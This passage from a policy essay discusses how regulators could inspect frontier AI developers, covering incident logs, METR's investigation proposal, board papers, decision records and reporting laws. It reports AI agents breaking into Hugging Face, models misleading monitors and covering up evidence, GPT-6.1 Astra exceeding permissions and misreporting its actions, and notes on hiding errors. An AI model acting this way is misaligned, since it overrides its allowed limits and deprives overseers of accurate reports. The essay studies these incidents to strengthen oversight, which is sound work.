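The two searches found 55 different events (40 + 25 − 10), so about 45 remain that neither found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 70 to 180 events, so the log could hold anywhere from 22 to 57 percent of them, and even at 57 percent the company would be missing many events.

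The method assumes that an event in the log is no more likely than any other to turn up in the sample. That assumption fails if both searches use the same detection tool. Suppose there were 200 attempts, and the company and the inspector both relied on a monitor that detects an attempt only when the model writes about it, which happened in 100 cases. The log could still hold 40, the sample 25 and the overlap 10. The formula would again give 100, because it estimates only the number of events the tool can detect. The log would hold only 20 percent of the true total.

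Different tools can also share a weakness. METR analysed the Hugging Face break-in using AI models similar to those involved in it. The rogue agents' reasoning often misled the models doing the analysis, METR's chief scientist said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If an inspector's model and the company's monitor are misled by the same reasoning, they will overlook the same events.

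OpenAI's monitor found every incident that staff had reported, plus others they had missed, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. This is good evidence that using the monitor is better than relying on staff reports. But if a monitor finds 40 events and staff find 10 of the same 40, the formula gives 40 × 10 ÷ 10, or 40, which implies that nothing is missing. That estimate may be too low, because staff probably notice the conspicuous events that a monitor also catches easily. METR's *Updates* records an October 2026 announcement that one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during a three-week test.

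The estimate can also be too high. If vague entries let the inspector recognise only five of the ten shared events, the formula gives 200. Exact times and model fingerprints prevent most of these mistakes. Reports from outsiders can serve as a second source because they don't depend on the company's monitor, but they are often hard to match. The research group Transluce publishes cases of agent activity on the public internet in its *Incident Investigations*, and in one case the group doesn't know which model was involved or who was running it. Outsiders also can't see events that stayed inside a company's network.

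### METR's proposal for investigations

An inspector can use a good log to identify which events deserve a deeper look. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating such events, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. According to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log incidents systematically under the plan, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation in depth.

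Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. They would trace how the agent's reasoning changed and determine whether it tried to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances.

The second set is about causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedy would reliably deal with the cause.

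Investigators can answer many of their first questions from transcripts, but transcripts can't show what an agent would have done in other circumstances. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also get complete transcripts or the original environments, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar events. In a more thorough investigation, developers could run the most direct and probably most expensive test of a cause, which is to retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

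METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower early findings to give the public the basic facts. The company would have to keep the checkpoints, environments and scoring code during that time, or nobody could reproduce the event. An embedded inspector could order the company to preserve them on the first day, before outside investigators arrive.

The investigation at OpenAI that summer was much more limited. Three people worked on site for a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026). The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR could describe the agents' behaviour in detail but had little chance to answer its own questions about causes. Tom's Guide reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too. METR would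 like to fill the role it proposes, though it takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments.

The proposal also focuses on the model, whereas many security specialists think the company's precautions were the main failure. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* finds merit in both views and argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. An investigator should therefore also ask who approved the environment, what they knew about its weaknesses and why nobody had fixed them.

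METR's investigators would still need the company's consent. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the body's investigations would begin only after clear triggers and be limited to the incident. These limits are sensible for a powerful agency, but they would leave most near misses to someone else, such as an embedded inspector.

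### Why companies have reason to log less

Every entry in a log is potential evidence against the company that wrote it. A near miss recorded in March makes it much harder for the company to claim in court that nobody could have foreseen a similar incident in May. A company that records 500 near misses also looks worse than one that records five, even if the second company isn't looking for them.

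*AI as Normal Technology* argues that developers should be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent incidents, but it also makes written warnings riskier to keep, because they can be used as evidence against the company. The law therefore has to put companies at less risk for keeping an honest log than for keeping an incomplete one.

One remedy is to protect people who report. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith. Such promises are useful, but the company judges whether it has kept them, and the dispute over the three employees OpenAI fired shows how hard that is to check from outside. American aviation has a stronger arrangement. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually won't penalize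 an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A law can also protect the company's analysis of an incident. American courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A law for AI developers could similarly protect a log entry and the discussion of what caused the incident, while leaving transcripts and other original records available to people who were harmed. Without that distinction, a company could make damaging evidence unusable by copying it into the log.

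Protection alone gives a company little reason to look for problems, so the law would also have to punish omissions. Suppose a company expects an honest entry to cost it $2 million in later lawsuits, and an inspector has a one in four chance of discovering the omission if the company leaves it out. Leaving it out costs the company a quarter of the fine on average, so the fine has to exceed $8 million. At a one in 20 chance, it has to exceed $40 million. Legal protection for entries and better independent searches both reduce the fine required.

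Federal law protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file when they suspect a customer of a crime, and regulators can fine them for failing to file. Banks respond by filing millions of reports a year, many of them mainly to protect themselves. Under similar rules, AI developers might file so many reports that the important events get buried. It would help to penalise a company only for omitting events that its monitors had flagged or its staff had reported. But a company could then avoid penalties by monitoring less, so the law would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring.

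For technical events, the simplest answer is to have each alert create an entry automatically, so that staff don't decide whether to record it. Staff can explain or reclassify an entry but not delete it. The company should also store the entries where its AI agents can't change them. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants companies to give the tools that record agents' actions the same protection as any other critical security system.

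Automatic entries won't cover most hazards. For example, if an engineer realises that a supposedly sealed environment has had an open connection for months, no alert will record the discovery, and the inspector will learn of it only if the engineer feels safe enough to write it down.

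## Board papers, management information and decision records

Even if an engineer writes down a warning, it still has to reach somebody who can stop the work, and several people may summarise it on the way. An inspector can trace the warning through management information, board papers and decision records.

A board paper is a document that managers send to the directors or one of their committees. Together with the minutes, it shows what the directors were given and when, but not whether they understood it. The absence of papers on a subject can be just as informative. In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX, partly because the board had not regularly discussed aircraft safety.

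At an AI developer, management information might include a daily count of monitoring alerts, a weekly table of test scores for the newest checkpoints and a list of overdue security repairs. It shows what managers could have known on a given date. If alerts doubled on Monday and a manager approved a larger training run on Wednesday, he can't later claim there was no sign of trouble, although he may have had good reason to think the alerts were false.

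A decision record shows who decided to train, use or release a model, what reasons they gave and what conditions they set. It is valuable mainly because it was written before the outcome was known, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Many important decisions never reach a board. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from choices such as how to set up a training run or a reinforcement learning environment. The only record of such a choice may be two lines of approval in a project tracker.

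These documents do not prove that a model is safe, because they record only what people believed about it. If a test missed a dangerous ability, the test report, the board paper and the approval can all be wrong even if they are consistent with each other.

### Tracing a finding upwards

The examiner who found the misrated property loans started with a figure in the board's report and checked it against the underlying files. Auditors call this vouching, and it exposes unsupported claims. They also work in the opposite direction, called tracing, by picking an original record and checking whether it appears in the summary. An inspector needs tracing to find omissions, because a board paper can leave out the worst test result and still contain only true statements.

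The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their managers reversed the advice at the urging of NASA officials. A presidential commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original advice. Anyone who checked only the company's final recommendation would have found it signed and in order.

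Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 20 percent of 50 simulated break-ins. The company has already announced that it will release the model on 20 May.

| Date | Document | What its writer reported | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Test log | 13 successes in 50 tasks, or 26 percent | Nothing |
| 13 May | Testers' report | 26 percent, or 18 percent without four successes that relied on a password left in the test by mistake; repeating the test would take nine days | Nothing important |
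| 15 May | Summary for the safety committee | "18 percent after correction, below the threshold" | The 26 percent, the dispute and the option of repeating the test |
| 17 May | Board paper | "All results are below our thresholds" | The score |
| 18 May | Decision record | Release approved; one tester "would have preferred more time" | The tester's reason |

The tester was much blunter in her message of 14 May. She wrote that real networks are full of forgotten passwords, so the four successes should count and the company couldn't claim to be below the threshold. Her colleague had a reasonable argument for excluding the successes, since the designers had meant the test to measure harder skills.

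Without deciding who was right, the inspector can establish from the documents that the board paper left out the dispute, and that an objection to the evidence turned into a wish for more time. She can also see that 18 percent is weaker evidence than the committee's summary implied, and that the committee should have reported that the test hadn't settled the question. If the 50 tasks are a fair sample of the break-ins a user might try, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 10 to 31 percent.

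Every summary leaves out most of the material behind it, so an omission isn't evidence of bad faith. The inspector should ask whether the omissions all favour the same decision. Suppose the testers' report contains 20 findings, 12 of them reassuring and eight worrying, and the board paper mentions six, all reassuring. Six findings chosen at random would all be reassuring only about 2.4 percent of the time (924 of 38,760 possible selections). Managers don't choose at random, but a good summary for directors ought to favour the worrying findings.

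Drafts can show who removed a finding and when. If the first draft of the committee's summary gave both figures, and a manager deleted the higher one an hour after a meeting about the release date, the inspector has a good reason to question him. The timing doesn't prove that he acted because of the release date, and the company's earlier decisions may be better evidence. If staff repeated all five disputed tests that had gone badly and none of the six that had gone well, the company has demanded more proof of bad news than of good news, perhaps without anyone intending it.

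The recorded dissent proves that whoever approved the release could have asked the tester for her reasons. A file with no dissent proves little, because staff may have agreed with the decision or given up objecting. The inspector also needs the reply to each dissent because, as in the London Whale case, a warning is much more informative when the inspector can see why a manager rejected it.

### Who decides at the developers

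Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse the decision. A major release should therefore leave records of the recommendation, the decision and whatever the committee received, which an inspector could compare as in the example.

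Other decisions may leave far fewer records. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. But the risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those used internally. For GPT-6 Astra, the company added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. If the process works as its name suggests, staff can't use a model until it passes. An inspector should ask who can grant an exception and how many models have failed, because a check that has never blocked a model is weak evidence of control.

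Decisions to train are easy to overlook because a run continues unless somebody stops it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Continuing would then be a documented decision instead of the default. OpenAI says this documentation would ideally be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment. For now, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

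A safety case would make an inspector's work easier because it links each claim to its evidence. But its writers choose that evidence, and they usually want to go ahead, so the inspector should ask for the best objection anyone raised during the writing. She should also check that the case fits the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, defines a safety case in terms of whether a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", so a case for releasing a model with safeguards doesn't cover training it without them. The file should also name the person who decides what is acceptable.

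OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes one such decision. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company held back a large reinforcement learning run, then restarted it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. An inspector would want to see the first and last versions of those requirements, evidence that the company had met each one, and the name of whoever confirmed it. She would also ask why any requirement had been dropped between the two versions.

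That same month Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the companies had different evidence or reached different conclusions from similar evidence, but inspectors might be able to tell from the companies' decision records.

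Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. The public and private versions of the August report differed, so an inspector needs to know which one a reader received. Under version 2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions and then had to share internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. This was a good rule because it sent staff objections to the directors along with the decision.

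Google DeepMind's counterpart is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose February 2025 version requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan goes for approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council. The wording doesn't specify which body decides in a particular case, so an inspector would have to establish that first. Google DeepMind is also a small part of Alphabet, so Alphabet's directors may never see a paper about any particular model.

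Outside scrutiny of all these bodies is recent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the three companies' policies, found that the companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI has now listed what its embedded assessors may receive. The list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff, but not board papers or decision records. Assessors might therefore not learn what the directors knew about a model, even if they received everything on the list.

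### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, it did worse in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

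Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised limits and preventing it from lazily giving up when it meets an obstacle. Astra had become less lazy, so the same training may have caused both the improvement and the problem, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

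The decision is fairly good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. The company announced it at an awkward time, the day before the annual developer conference where it has often presented new products. But the press accounts give no scores, and they leave out what the threshold was, when OpenAI set it and who made the decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, so an inspector could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor on both. She would want the newer model's results on the same tests, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and any argument staff made for releasing the model anyway. If nobody argued for release, the decision may have been easy, and she would then learn little from it about how OpenAI handles close ones.

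She would also ask whether staff kept using the model. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI also wants internal development to be safe, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A different standard for internal use can be reasonable because staff can watch the model more closely, but a model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions could do serious damage inside a company that lets it edit training code. The file should show what OpenAI let the model do after 28 September.

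OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI reports that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer fault may be much milder, and omitting an obstacle isn't the same as lying about an action. With the files on both models, an inspector could check whether OpenAI had held them to the same standard. If, for example, the limit on misleading reports had risen from 3 percent of tasks in September to 6 percent in November, she would ask who approved the change and whether that person had already seen the new model's score.

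### Papers for show, decisions in chat and legal privilege

Staff who know that an inspector will read the file may write it for her. They might produce a tidy account after the real decision, or mention every conceivable risk so that nobody can accuse them of hiding one. Almost no director would learn much from a 300-page board paper that arrives the evening before a meeting, even if it discloses everything. The inspector can check tidy accounts against records that software made earlier, such as test logs. For long papers, she should ask how much time the directors had to read them and what questions they asked. She should also avoid prescribing a template, because staff would learn to fill it in to satisfy her.

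Decisions may also move into speech or chat. A researcher told NPR that none of the assessors at OpenAI can read its internal Slack. A decision that staff make there could therefore be invisible to them. Letting an inspector read every channel might drive staff to talk elsewhere. A narrower rule would require a short signed record before anyone starts a large training run, gives a model important new permissions or releases it. The inspector could then compare these records with the inventory of models. If the inventory lists 40 deployments that need a record and she finds only 31 records, she has nine decisions to ask about. In ARI's story, the company's safety framework names a chief safety officer who is accountable for carrying it out, so the inspector knows whom to ask. The signed records would still leave out most of the argument behind each decision, so she would need interviews to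 recover it.

Legal privilege is harder to overcome. A lawyer's memo on whether the safety framework permits a release may be the most candid document about the decision, and a company can usually keep confidential legal advice from investigators. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a company can't make a test result privileged by emailing it to a lawyer. However, if its lawyers commission the only good analysis of why a disputed result never reached the board, the company might be able to withhold that analysis.

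The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to produce documents on the July break-in, including every earlier draft. It also requires the names of employees who raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and any documents on those concerns. If OpenAI withholds a document as privileged, it must list the document's date, subject, author and recipients, and the legal basis for withholding it. An inspector could learn a good deal from such a list. For example, if it shows that a lawyer sent eight engineers a memo about a model two days before its release, she can ask the engineers what they knew about the model, even though she can't read the memo. She should be careful about asking for the names of people who complained, because the request could discourage complaints.

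Demanding documents after an incident can be slow and contentious. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An inspector with standing access would see most records when the company made them, before any lawsuit.

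A law on inspectors could reduce the conflict over privilege by giving developers the same protection that banks have had since 2006 for privileged papers they share with a regulator. It could also require staff to write a separate factual account of each major decision, covering the test results, who received them and what they decided. Developers could keep their lawyers' opinions private, but they couldn't use them as a reason to withhold the facts.

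## Standard periodic reports and discretionary access

Developers already have to send governments some facts, mostly in periodic reports, whether or not an inspector visits. An inspector with discretionary access, by contrast, decides what to look at.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed American example. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the danger to the public is imminent. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the largest developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months.

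Incident reports don't have to include much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face very probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground.

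New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the three state laws have common requirements and that Congress should build on them.

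The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like SB 53, it would require large developers to summarise the risks of internal use every three months, unless they agree another schedule with the Commerce Department. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This is better than the bank rule, which counts the time only from when the bank determines that an event qualifies. The bill also counts any loss of control as an incident, whether or not anybody is hurt, though it doesn't define "loss of control".

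The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrats will control the Energy and Commerce Committee in the next Congress, with Frank Pallone in line to chair it.

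The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models without undue delay. The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, adds deadlines that depend on the harm.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if life is at risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
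| Regular reports | Summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Report on each model at release, updated at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
| Can officials look for themselves? | No | Only through private verifiers | Yes, in certain cases |

Only the European law clearly gives officials a right to inspect for themselves. The European Commission can demand documents. If these don't settle whether the company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation of a model and require access to the model and its source code. This is a strong power, but it is for investigating particular questions and doesn't place officials at the company day to day.

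Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would rely on private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier could ask for unredacted records, systems and staff interviews, and would report to the department at least every six months. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time and read the papers behind it. They could therefore have a verifier examine a problem, but they couldn't open a record the verifier hadn't collected. The developer would also choose its own verifier.

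The FRONTIER Act has much stronger penalties than California's law. Both cap penalties at $1 million per violation, but the federal bill would count each day as a separate violation, so a developer that hid an incident for a month could face $30 million in penalties. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same area. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan, warns that Congress could override state laws before a federal replacement works. The bill carries some of that risk, because it would give the department 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system but sets no later start date for the limits on states.

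### Delay

Suppose companies file a report at the deadline, 30 days after each quarter ends. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so the regulator waits 30 days to learn of an event that happened on the last day of the quarter and about 120 days to learn of one that happened on the first. If events are spread evenly over the quarter, the average delay is about 75 days (45 + 30).

Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in the 75 days between the average event and the report, and it doubles in the worst case, when the delay is about four months. The three unreleased models that METR learned of at Anthropic finished training about six weeks apart. At that pace, a regulator facing the worst-case delay would read about a problem with one such model after two successors had finished training.

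More frequent reports would solve much of this. If reports were monthly and due ten days after the month ends, the average delay would fall to about 25 days, during which the same measure grows by about 15 percent. Companies could also send some figures automatically every day. Reports triggered by events are faster still, but a company can't send one until it notices the event, which took OpenAI at least a week in the Hugging Face case.

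Inspectors can also learn of events late. A team that reviews each part of a company once a quarter will learn of an event there 45 days later on average, unless somebody mentions it sooner. Delay alone is therefore a fairly weak argument for inspectors over reports. The stronger argument is that inspectors can follow up the same day, whereas an official who finds something odd in a quarterly report has to write to the company and wait for a reply.

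### Comparability, cost and fairness

Reports ought to let officials compare companies, as standard regulatory filings do for banks, but this works only if every company measures the same thing. If AI agents start 600 of a company's 1,000 experiments and nobody checks 200 of those before they finish, the company could report that 60 percent or 20 percent of its experiments are autonomous, depending on the definition. Khan points out that the state laws, the European code and companies' voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

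Inspectors do worse on this point because each team follows different leads and gets used to one company's habits. A regulator can correct for this by having some staff examine the same question at every company. In ARI's fictional account, the federal testers specialise in one kind of risk, such as hacking, and test for it at every developer.

Reports also cost much less than resident teams. If an analyst needs two weeks for each report, quarterly reports from twelve companies take 96 analyst-weeks a year, or about two people's time. Twelve resident teams of eleven would need 132 people and cost about $40 million a year at $300,000 per person.

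Standard reports are also fairer. A company knows the questions in advance, its rivals answer the same ones, and it can challenge an unlawful demand in court. With discretionary access, an inspector may ask one company for 500 transcripts and another for 5,000, and the second can't easily find out whether she had a good reason. The regulator should at least make her write down the reason and have someone outside her team review it.

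But a standard form can put the more careful company at a disadvantage, because better monitoring finds more incidents to report. ARI's blueprint sensibly bars the regulator from penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. The forms also cost a small company proportionally more. The FRONTIER Act would address this by applying most duties only to companies that spend heavily on AI. Representative Scott Franklin argues that this would spare start-ups, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

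### Gaming the form

A company that knows exactly what a form measures can improve the number without improving anything else. Suppose agents produce 1,000 important pieces of work and staff review 100 of them, a review rate of 10 percent. If the company also counts 1,000 trivial formatting changes, each of which an employee approves with a click, the rate rises to 55 percent (1,100 of 2,000), although staff still review only 100 of the important pieces.

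Companies can also time their activity to look better in periodic reports. Before it failed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used short-term transactions to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, which made it look less indebted. An AI developer could similarly pause its autonomous jobs on the day the form covers. Asking for an average over the whole quarter would prevent this, but the people who fill in a form usually understand its weaknesses better than its designers do, so they could find other ways to game it.

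Prohibitions on lying only partly help. The FRONTIER Act would make it illegal to knowingly convey a false impression in the reports that accompany a model's release, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could probably defend the review rate of 55 percent under that exception if the form hadn't defined a piece of work.

Companies can game inspectors too, by coaching staff before interviews or giving inspectors more documents than they can read. They can also learn an inspector's habits. If she always reads the transcripts with the highest risk scores, staff may take less care with the others. Choosing some records at random makes her habits harder to exploit, since staff can't know in advance which ones she will open.

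### Finding what nobody thought to ask about

The strongest argument for discretionary access is that a reporting form contains only questions somebody has already thought of. A form written a year earlier would probably not have asked about messages from one version of a model to the next, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on hiding errors, but an inspector reading transcripts for another reason could have found them.

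A regulator could add an open question to the periodic report, such as "What surprised you this quarter?" This is worth doing, and some staff would answer honestly. But the company would still decide what counts as surprising, and its lawyers would probably read the answer before the regulator did.

This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Inspectors also tend to look for familiar problems, and a small team sees only a tiny share of the records. Finding something unexpected takes time that isn't already committed to a checklist. Inspectors who spend every week checking that the company has filled in its forms correctly can hardly use the discretion the law gives them.

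Once an inspector has found a new kind of problem, reports are a good way to find out how common it is. For example, if she finds hidden notes at one company, the regulator can ask every developer to search for them and report the count next quarter. ARI provides for this by allowing reporting requirements to be tightened in response to an examination's findings.

### Checking a filing against an inspector's estimate

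ARI combines the two methods most closely in its plan for tracking how much companies have automated their AI research. The plan borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file a standard report every quarter and a separate notice when something important happens.

Each developer would file figures in four areas: data and training inputs, algorithms and model design, experiments, and safety and evaluation. The main figures would be ones an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Staff estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work a model replaced, would only supplement them. If a large change occurred between reports, the developer would have to give notice within four business days of discovering it.

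In ARI's story, the company hands much of its testing to a new system of agents. The share of testing done autonomously rises by more than 40 percent, and the share of work that people review falls. The head of the resident team already knew the company was automating more of its testing, but she learned how much only from the notice. She then plans an examination to check whether the new review rate is accurate.

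The resident team also makes its own estimate each quarter. Suppose the company reports that 30 percent of the computing power for experiments went to autonomous work. An inspector picks 200 chip-hours at random from the log of the system that assigns jobs to chips, so that large jobs count in proportion to the computing power they use. She finds that 90 of the 200, or 45 percent, went to autonomous work. The margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

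The gap may have an innocent explanation. The company might count a job as supervised if an engineer approved the plan, while the inspector counts it as autonomous if nobody watched it run. She can test this by reclassifying her 200 cases under the company's definition. If the gap remains, the company may have left something out of its report. For example, omitting a rented cluster that ran only autonomous jobs and supplied a fifth of the computing power would explain nearly all of the gap, since the true autonomous share would then be 44 percent (0.8 × 30 + 20).

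Tracking the gap over time is also useful. If the company's figure is always about 5 points below the inspector's, they probably disagree on a definition. If the gap suddenly grows to 15 points, the regulator's head office can send extra staff to find out what changed. A regulator with too few inspectors could use such gaps to decide which companies to examine first.

ARI calls this a double-blind test, which it is only if neither side sees the other's number first. In the story, the company sends its notice of a material change through the resident team, so the inspectors could easily anchor on the company's figure. They should send their estimate to head office before they see the quarterly filing.

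### The case for reports alone

There is a good argument for starting with reports, though few people in this debate want reports alone. Companies and officials can set them up quickly because templates already exist, and Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's plan closest to ready. Reports also need few expert staff, give officials little power to abuse, and leave most trade secrets inside the company.

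Reports also help a government that doesn't yet know what to regulate. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported transparency laws for this reason. The company's leaders expected serious dangers but weren't sure what form, and they feared that detailed rules would create pointless work while missing the real risks. Reports would supply the evidence for better rules later.

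Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now thinks this stage is over. He wants mandatory testing by a government agency or authorised private bodies, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. He had always presented transparency as preparation for further measures, so this doesn't prove his earlier view was wrong. But it weakens the case for stopping at transparency, because one of the laws' main supporters believes they have served that purpose.

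OpenAI's plan relies more on disclosure. It adds yearly audits and a government test before release, but the testers could only recommend changes, and the company would still decide whether to release the model. OpenAI also proposes regular assessments by certified private organisations, partly because tests tied to releases may not show governments how abilities develop. Its incident reports would cover deployed models, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

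The remaining weakness is that the company writes the report and decides what to leave out. Khan notes that the grounds for redaction in OpenAI's plan could cover almost anything, and that an audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework doesn't test whether the company's report is complete. Khan proposes a fixed list of contents, a confidential unredacted copy for the regulator and somebody to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act includes much of this. An unredacted report is an improvement, but it still contains only what the company chose to write. Somebody also has to read it critically, as the savings and loan regulator found when it kept receiving returns after most of its supervisors had resigned.

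### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Another way to limit the government's role is to have the industry pay for its own inspectors. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

The idea spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed it in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

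These plans differ in how much the body's staff could see. Under Google's plan, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Thomas would make membership compulsory and have examiners audit the whole life of a model, including the choice of data and training, even if the model is used only inside the company. His plan is therefore much closer to discretionary access than to a system of reports, though the examiners wouldn't be government officials.

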